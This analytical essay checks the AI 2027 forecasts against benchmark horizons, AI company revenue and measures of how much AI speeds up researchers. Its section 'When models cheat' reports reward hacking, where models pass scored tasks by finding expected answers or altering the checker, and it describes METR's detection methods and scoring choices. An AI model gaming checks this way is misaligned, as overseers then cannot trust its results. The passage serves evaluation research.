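Naam thinks the benchmarks overstate what AI can do, since task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's records of real work are only minutes at 80% success. Using those figures would make the shortfall far larger, but it would compare the scenario with a different kind of task. *AI 2027* uses METR's definition of task length and allows that real work could be harder.

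### When the tasks run out

To measure a model precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and enough that it can't. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human completion times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

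The estimated horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. Suppose a model solves two of five very long tasks and its successor solves three, raising the success rate from 40% to 60%. If those five tasks alone determined the horizon, and the curve were as steep as GPT-5's, the one extra success would make the horizon 2.7 times as long. METR's calculation uses all the tasks, but the short ones contribute little once a model solves nearly all of them.

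In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of a model released two months earlier. The interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

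Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But models improve quickly enough that the new tasks also become too easy. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, METR needs tasks eight times as long every year to keep the same margin.

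### When models cheat

A model can also sometimes pass an automatically scored task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the program that checks its work. AI researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches and other AI models, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR didn't consider the results robust.

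Counting cheating as failure is the better choice for predicting an Automated Coder (AC), because a company can't replace its engineers with an AI that fakes its results. But it can understate what the model can do. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and better training could make it do so without increasing its underlying ability. The most useful report gives scores with and without counting cheating as failure, along with the share of runs that involved cheating.

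### Faulty and saturated benchmarks

Scores can also stop rising because the benchmark itself is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without any gain in skill.

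Those faults affect the check on *AI 2027*. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones made up at least 16% of it. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score at most about 84%, just below the scenario's forecast of 85%. Models can pass some faulty problems by luck or memory, so 84% isn't a strict limit. But the closer a forecast is to that level, the weaker a miss is as evidence about coding ability. Faulty tests probably don't explain the whole shortfall in August 2025, because the 75% score was well below 84%.

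FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was affected by both errors and saturation. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

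On benchmarks where every strong model now scores nearly 100%, a far better model could score only slightly higher. These benchmarks therefore add almost no information to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about which model is strongest. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but the index then depends increasingly on the few that still separate the best models, so errors in those matter more.

### Judgment and real work

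A benchmark with many long, well-designed tasks would still leave out much of what researchers do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks rarely involve working with others, managing scarce resources or facing serious consequences for mistakes. He also objects that its sample of human testers is small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

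METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. But it also found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though at very different horizons. The doubling time may therefore apply more widely than the horizon. Witkin's conclusion is too strong if forecasters use the series to track the speed of improvement, but his objections are serious for anyone who treats a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of an employee's job.

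The November report included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which needs research taste, than for the AC. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

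Epoch found a similar gap between models' scores on its index and their performance on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

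## Checking against company revenue

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, unlike benchmarks, which show how AI performs on tasks that researchers have chosen. *AI 2027* forecast the leading company's revenue and valuation, which forecasters can compare with company accounts.

### The forecasts and the results

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI companies' revenue triples over 2025 and OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, Dean (2025) expected the leading company's revenue to keep growing about 3x a year and reach an annualized $50 billion by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives slightly different revenue figures for the same path, $18 billion in 2025 and $55 billion in 2026, along with valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 and $2.5 trillion in 2026.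 A discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog that had reviewed the scenario, adds valuations of $1 trillion for April 2026 and $3 trillion for December.

| | *AI 2027* | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18B | About $20B (OpenAI) |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55B | $68B in the third quarter (Anthropic) |
| Valuation of $500B | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of $1T | April 2026 | $965B in May 2026 (Anthropic) |
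| Valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5T–$3T | $1.5T–$2T expected in November (Anthropic) |

Anthropic's revenue is ahead of the forecast. If the scenario's revenue grows steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion, it doesn't reach $68 billion until March 2027, so Anthropic reached that level about seven months early.

The table switches companies because Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. Always choosing the higher figure could make the forecast look more accurate than it was, but OpenAI alone was also on track. The scenario's path reaches about $27 billion in mid-May 2026, and OpenAI's reported revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was also about $27 billion.

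Valuation is slightly behind the scenario. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that Anthropic wants a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it goes public. If it reaches that valuation in mid-November, it will be one to four months behind the scenario. Valuation is also weaker evidence than revenue, because it depends on what investors expect AI to earn later. If investors read *AI 2027* and believed it, valuations would rise without any change in the technology.

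Anthropic's rising valuation also accounts for most of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. Some of its lenders can convert their loans into shares, and accounting rules treat the growing value of that right as a loss. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the net loss to changes in value of this kind. Anthropic's operating loss was $1.3 billion.

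The forecast also depended on what the company would sell. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, worked out how OpenAI could reach about $100 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) breaks the total down as follows:

| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8B | $14.5B |
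| Business software | $2.3B | $17.4B |
| AI agents | $0.5B | $62.6B |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B |

In the forecast, two-thirds of 2027 revenue comes from agents that do much of a worker's job. A company that reached $100 billion by selling chatbot subscriptions would match the forecast's revenue figure without supporting the reasoning behind it. The evidence so far favors agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as one of the main contributors to the company's growth.

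### Why revenue is useful but indirect

Revenue is harder to train for than a benchmark score because customers bring problems the developer hasn't seen. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo called revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Lifland thought it deserved much more weight than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI.

The blog's author agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was far lower than it would be if AI could do everything its benchmark scores imply. He attributed the gap to the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses and to weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Revenue can therefore support the claim that AI is improving quickly and still be a reason not to take its benchmark scores at face value.

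Customers who buy AI out of curiosity or because their competitors have it probably explain little of Anthropic's growth, since customers who were only experimenting would tend to cut back after a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers who each paid at least $100,000 over twelve months also grew, from about 950 to 11,900.

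Not all the revenue is good evidence of useful work, though. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies, according to Nolan. That would be about $2 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* raises a concern about distillation, in which other developers buy a model's answers to train their own models. These buyers clearly think the model is good, but they may stop paying once they have copied it.

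Even when customers pay for useful work, that work is rarely AI research, so revenue is relevant to the forecasts only through the more general claim that AI is becoming able to do valuable work.

### Run rate and booked revenue

A company's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. Companies and reporters also call the run rate annualized revenue or, for subscriptions, annual recurring revenue (ARR). Booked revenue is what the company records under accounting rules for a given period.

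The difference is large when revenue is growing quickly. If revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year at a steady rate, and the run rate at the end of the year is *R*, then

$$\text{booked revenue for the year} = R \times \frac{1 - 1/g}{\ln g}.$$

A company whose revenue run rate triples to $55 billion over a year will have booked about $33 billion that year. If the run rate grows twelvefold, the booked total is 37% of the final run rate.

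Run rate and booked revenue are easy to confuse, as Anthropic's figures show. Its run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Its booked revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint (2026), which cites the prospectus the company filed with US regulators. Both figures can be right, because most of 2025's growth came late in the year.

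The prospectus also makes it possible to check the run rates that Anthropic had announced or given to investors:

| Date | Run rate | Per quarter | Booked revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4B | $1.0B | $1.38B in July–September 2025 |
| January 2026 | Over $9B | $2.25B | $2.05B in October–December 2025 |
| Late May 2026 | Over $47B | $11.75B | $11.56B in April–June 2026 |

The figures agree well, with no sign that Anthropic exaggerated. Revenue grew during the third quarter of 2025, so the quarter's total should be higher than the July run rate implies. The May run rate is close to the average for its quarter.

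The $55 billion forecast is a run rate, so the right comparison is with Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter multiplied by four, which is $68 billion. Someone who used the $33.2 billion it booked in the first nine months of 2026 would wrongly conclude that the company was far behind the forecast.

### Anthropic's growth by quarter

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue for the second quarter and for the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting known periods from longer totals gives the quarters in between. To turn quarterly growth into a yearly rate, multiply the growth factor by itself four times:

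| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38B | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.05B | 1.48x | 4.8x |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73B | 2.31x | 29x |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56B | 2.44x | 36x |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96B | 1.47x | 4.6x |

The yearly rate exaggerates differences between quarters. Quarterly growth fell substantially, from 2.44x to 1.47x, but raising both figures to the fourth power makes the drop look much larger, from 36x to 4.6x. No company could have kept up the second quarter's pace for long, since another year of it would have brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $400 billion a quarter.

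Revenue growth still slowed in the third quarter, in dollars as well as in percentages. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), relaying CNBC, also describes the quarter as a slowdown.

But growth in the third quarter was almost the same as at the end of 2025. There may have been two exceptional quarters between two ordinary ones, or growth may have begun a longer decline. One quarter isn't enough to tell which. If revenue grows 1.47x again in the last quarter of 2026, it will reach about $25 billion. Growth well below 1.47x would be the first sign of a longer decline.

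One quarter of revenue data can sometimes be enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether Anthropic will reach the scenario's $55 billion run rate by the end of 2026. Its quarterly revenue would have to fall by 19% for it to finish the year below that rate. Barring a drastic change, Anthropic will at least meet the 2026 forecast, which was probably too low.

Comparing the same quarter in successive years removes seasonal effects and smooths out short bursts. On this measure Anthropic's revenue grew 12.3x, about four times the growth factor in the scenario. The periods an article compares are worth checking, because they can be mislabelled. Asianet Newsable gives $11.5 billion as the revenue "a year earlier", but that was the previous quarter's figure, so its article wrongly implies that revenue grew by half in a year.

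### OpenAI's reported revenue

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it has no public prospectus yet. Its chief financial officer said annualized revenue had passed $20 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. For later periods, outsiders mostly depend on investor research and leaks. PitchBook (2026) gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Sacra's *OpenAI* (2026) gives the same figure, then $6.7 billion for the second quarter and an annualized $40 billion in July.

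The estimates for September are much further apart. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). FutureSearch (2026) estimated about $50 billion. At the scenario's pace, that gap equals about four months of revenue growth.

Leaks about Anthropic were fairly accurate. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company expected $10.9 billion in revenue in the second quarter, and it booked 6% more. Before the third-quarter results came out, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, within 1% of the booked figure. That is some reason to trust similar reports about OpenAI, but the Anthropic reports covered revenue for a whole quarter, and a run rate leaves more room for choices about which weeks or contracts to count.

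Even with the lower estimate for OpenAI, the two companies' combined revenue run rate grew about fourfold in nine months. It was about $29 billion at the start of 2026. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, to FutureSearch's estimate for OpenAI gives about $118 billion. This growth already meets Kokotajlo's condition for expecting the milestones sooner, at least for these two companies.

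### What else changes revenue

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 2.44x and OpenAI's grew 1.18x, or 36x and 1.9x as yearly rates. Anthropic grew faster because it was winning a larger share of the market. The difference can't be mainly due to capability, since the AI Futures Project had put the capability gap between the top American companies at no more than two months.

OpenAI did better in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attributes Anthropic's slower growth to users' dislike of some of its models, problems over data retention with its Fable model, and the impressive GPT-6 Astra. Some people also claim that customers use less AI in the summer. He expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

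Combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue removes the effect of customers moving between them. The total rose from $10.4 billion in the first quarter to $18.3 billion in the second, or 1.75x. If OpenAI's annual run rate averaged $45 billion in the third quarter, it booked about $11 billion, and the combined total grew about 1.5x. So combined growth probably slowed, and changes in market share explain only part of Anthropic's slowdown.

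The supply of chips also limits revenue. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so customers and researchers compete for the same capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which CNN Chile describes as significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts. Anthropic probably paid the higher price because it had more uses for chips than it had planned for, and its revenue may understate demand.

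Future growth needs more computing capacity too. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. In the third quarter the figure was about $1.70. Its contracts commit it to paying $69.8 billion for computing in the twelve months after September. At those ratios, that much computing would support roughly $120 billion to $145 billion of revenue, about four times what it booked in the previous twelve months. Even if the models improved faster than anyone expected, another year of twelvefold growth would require many more chips or much more revenue from each one.

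Revenue can understate or overstate AI progress, depending on prices. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about 50x a year. If the price of a job falls by 80% and customers buy five times as many, revenue stays the same although AI is doing five times the work. A company can also increase revenue by selling below cost. That doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's growth, since its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 two quarters later.

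AI companies' revenues are harder to compare because there are two ways to record sales made through other companies. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a marketplace that keeps $20, the AI company might record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs (gross accounting) or just $80 of revenue (net accounting). If half its sales went through such marketplaces, gross accounting would make its total revenue 11% higher than net accounting would. That could change which of two similar companies appears larger, but it can't explain revenue that more than doubles in a quarter.

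The same problem affects OpenAI's forecasts. Its managers have suggested a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of 2026 without specifying the accounting method. FutureSearch (2026) estimates that if this is gross, the net figure would be in the low-to-mid $60 billion range.

Finally, businesses may adopt AI in a rush that they can't repeat. A firm that gives a coding agent to all 10,000 of its programmers after a trial with 1,000 may spend ten times as much on the same model. FutureSearch attributes OpenAI's third-quarter surge to a backlog of such deployments and expects growth to slow to 20–25% a quarter in the first half of 2027. A decision by one large customer could also noticeably change quarterly growth. Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each.

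### When revenue and research move apart

Revenue can exceed a forecast while research acceleration falls short of it, because many valuable jobs don't require skill at AI research. FutureSearch expected the agents' revenue to come from five kinds of work: personal assistance, customer service, analysis and consulting, software engineering, and research. An AI could earn a great deal from the first three without being good at choosing experiments. In the first grading of *AI 2027*, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and uplift was behind it.

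High revenue can still speed up AI progress by paying for more chips, but that part of the speedup is not AI-attributable.

Revenue growth is relevant to the accuracy of the *AI 2027* forecasts, although a commenter at Second Thoughts argued that today's models have inherent limits and that revenue is therefore irrelevant. In the scenario, the company sells its coding agents throughout 2026, so weak revenue that year would have been evidence against the forecast. Strong revenue is less informative, since people would also expect it if AI became very useful at ordinary work and then stopped improving.

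Research can also accelerate without revenue growing. In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its new model, Agent-2, and uses it for research instead. Dean also projected that leading companies would shift computing power from serving customers to research. If a company cut the share of its chips serving customers from half to a fifth and used the rest for research, its revenue would fall by 60%, assuming it earned the same amount per chip serving customers. Its chips for research would increase by 60%. Under the formula from Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, this would speed up software progress by about 24%, not counting any help from the unreleased model.

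Falling revenue in 2027 could mean that customers are losing interest or that a company has found a better use for its chips. Outsiders can't tell which unless they know how the company divides its computing power and whether it sells its best model.

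## Measuring how much AI helps researchers inside companies

Revenue depends mostly on what customers do with AI, so forecasters can't use it to measure how much AI helps the people who build it. They have four ways of estimating that: randomized trials, staff surveys, figures for the share of work AI does, and logs of the tasks researchers give to AI agents. The uplift figures published in 2026 run from 1.04x to about 12x. Some of that spread is real, because the models improved quickly. Much of the rest comes from differences in whom each method covers and what it counts.

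### Randomized trials

Only in a randomized trial do researchers observe people working without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

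The slowdown finding is out of date because the AI tools dated from February to June 2025. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is still relevant because most later uplift figures rely on people's beliefs.

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February as changes in task time. To turn these into uplift, divide the time without AI by the time with it, so that 18% less time becomes 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x:

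| Trial | Change in task time | Uplift | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x–0.98x |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x–1.61x |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x–1.18x |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the trial lost the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased these refusals. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

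In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to 19 hours and the other three to two hours. The ten tasks take 200 hours without AI and 139 with it, an uplift of 1.44x. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the remaining seven take 140 hours without AI and 133 with it, so the measured uplift is only 1.05x.

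*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high, which is some evidence against a very large hidden effect. But it had to infer the missing effects from the developers who took part, and those who refused may have been benefiting far more from AI.

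The trial had other problems. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers produced work of a different quality when they used AI, and one never completed any of the tasks that had to be done without it.

Neither trial included employees of an AI company, and a company that ran its own would face the same difficulties. METR is considering alternatives. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also reduce task selection, but more people would refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. All of these designs get harder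 to run as AI becomes more useful, because people give up more by working without it.

### Staff surveys

A company can survey its staff after every new model without asking anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic's employees reported an average coding uplift of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, in April 2026. Users of the company's best internal model later reported about 12x.

The 4x is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. If four people answer 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 20x, the ordinary average is 6.6x and the geometric mean is 3.7x. But a geometric mean doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. Developers in METR's early 2025 study thought their tasks had taken about 0.8 times as long with AI, when they had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their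 4x would be 2.7x and the later 12x would be 8x.

There is no particular reason to expect a different group with much better tools to make the same error. In August, Kokotajlo weighed the trials against the surveys and put coding uplift at 2x. He also cited Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. Both figures are informed guesses, and both are much lower than Anthropic's employees reported.

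The change from one survey to the next is better evidence than the level. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the factor cancels out, and the rise from 1.25x to 4x is a 3.2-fold increase whatever the true starting point was. The factor doesn't cancel out if the exaggeration grows, which it could well do, since people who haven't programmed without AI for a year may no longer remember how long things used to take. The 12x also comes from a narrower group, the users of one model, who may be more enthusiastic than the rest of the staff. The rise from 4x to 12x therefore combines a better model with a change in who answered.

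OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents, a question they can answer without imagining their own speed. In the November results, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

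These answers can be turned into rough uplift figures. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without them, each person must be 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as productive. For computing power, Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives the uplift *u* that exactly makes up for losing 30% of the chips:

$$u^{0.55} \times 0.7^{0.45} = 1, \quad \text{so } u \approx 1.34.$$

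So OpenAI's researchers value their agents as if the uplift were somewhere around 1.3x to 1.7x. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate and far below the answers Anthropic's staff gave when asked directly about speed. The comparison isn't exact, because people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and if they assumed they could fall back on older agents, their answers leave out the help those agents already provide.

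The headcount question involves the same kind of choice between engineers and AI as the definition of the Automated Coder (AC). If OpenAI put its question to software engineering teams alone, an answer of 100% would correspond to the AC. No other survey question about uplift has an endpoint that matches the milestone so closely, although the company's decision could differ from its employees' answers.

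In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The question is not worth repeating because almost everyone already gives the same answer.

### Automation shares and hours of use

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does the work while people supervise. The company used its own models to rate the work, so a change in the rating model could shift the percentage even if the work stayed the same.

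The index rose very quickly, but 26% implies an uplift of only 1.35x if work led by Claude takes no human time and everything else takes as long as before. People would then spend 74% of the time they used to, and 1 ÷ 0.74 is 1.35. Time spent supervising Claude would lower the uplift, while Claude's help with the other 74% of the work, which the index leaves out, would raise it.

AI's share of the work can also rise without saving anyone time. A team that does 100 hours of work a week might start using agents for 35 hours' worth of extra checks that nobody would have done by hand. AI would then lead 35 of 135 hours, or 26% of the work, but the people would be as busy as before. The extra checks may be worth having, but they're worth less than the work the team already considered necessary.

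Hours of use have the same weakness, because they measure an input, like electricity. A researcher who starts sixteen agents and throws away most of what they produce still uses many hours of agent work. In mid-August, according to OpenAI, its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work (agent-days) for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-days a day, 11 times as many as in May. The median researcher's use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with figures like these.

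OpenAI also tracks some results of the work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. Fewer people were asking for help in an internal technical support channel, which fits employees' reports that agents are good at troubleshooting. One team stopped holding its help sessions. These are believable signs of time saved, but they would be hard to convert into a multiplier.

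Task counts also give little information about who has the ideas, which matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two and a half months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only a few recollections, but asking researchers after each new model where their ideas came from would be a simple indicator of AI's research taste.

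### Logs of real tasks

Task logs record what happened when researchers gave agents real work. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

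In November the company published rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The rates differ greatly between kinds of work. Besides the figures in OpenAI's own summary, this table uses iXBT's report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

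| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication as a whole | 69% |
| Analysis as a whole | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Because of these differences, the overall success rate can change even when the models don't. If a tenth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for running models, agents succeed on about 30% of them. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring to half of the tasks, the rate rises to 52%. That increase of about 22 percentage points is almost as large as the gain OpenAI reported between March and October. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate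 may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI could solve most of the problem by calculating the success rate for each kind of work and combining the rates using the same shares every month.

Unclear outcomes are another source of error. In September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

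The rates can still be used to estimate uplift if checking time is known. Take a task that would occupy a researcher for three hours. The researcher gives it to an agent, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At October's success rate of 46%, the average time is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.54 \times 3 \approx 1.95 \text{ hours},$$

which is an uplift of 1.54x. At March's 23% it would have been 1.13x. If checking takes an hour, though, even the October rate gives only 1.15x. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so checking time may matter as much as the success rate. This calculation also assumes that failed work has no value, when a researcher can often fix it more quickly than starting again.

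In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it described as a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the logs, a month later its agents were completing without help about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. These claims can both be true, because OpenAI's definition includes no success rate and allows human direction. A forecast of the intern's arrival could be checked only against the company's own announcement.

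Google published similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, though some parts of the process are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI was more positive in September, when it said its data was consistent with many staff members' impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research.

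### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used these logs to estimate the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then estimated what METR's benchmark would give for the same companies' models, using the relationship between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the 80% time horizon. These estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam concludes that forecasters should stop relying on benchmarks now that they have data from actual work.

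Some of the gap comes from METR's human times, since newcomers to a project may take up to ten times as long as people who know it. Naam accepts this but points out that the gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves 3.3x at OpenAI and 4.1x at Google. If newcomers take only three times as long, the remaining gaps are 11x or more.

Vague requests also account for some of it. METR's tasks all have clear instructions and a possible solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something ambiguous or impossible. The log then includes a failure that no worker could have avoided. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and for faults in the agents' tools, and he believes the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

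But an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that adjustment. If 10% of requests are hopeless, agents have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, this makes the 80% horizon 2.3 times too short. If 15% are hopeless, it is 5.4 times too short, and if more than 20% are, agents can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and is only 1.5 times too short when 15% of requests are hopeless.

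The success level matters just as much for the claim that the gap is widening. OpenAI's rates for March and October are enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve for each month, placing each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range (about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
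| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

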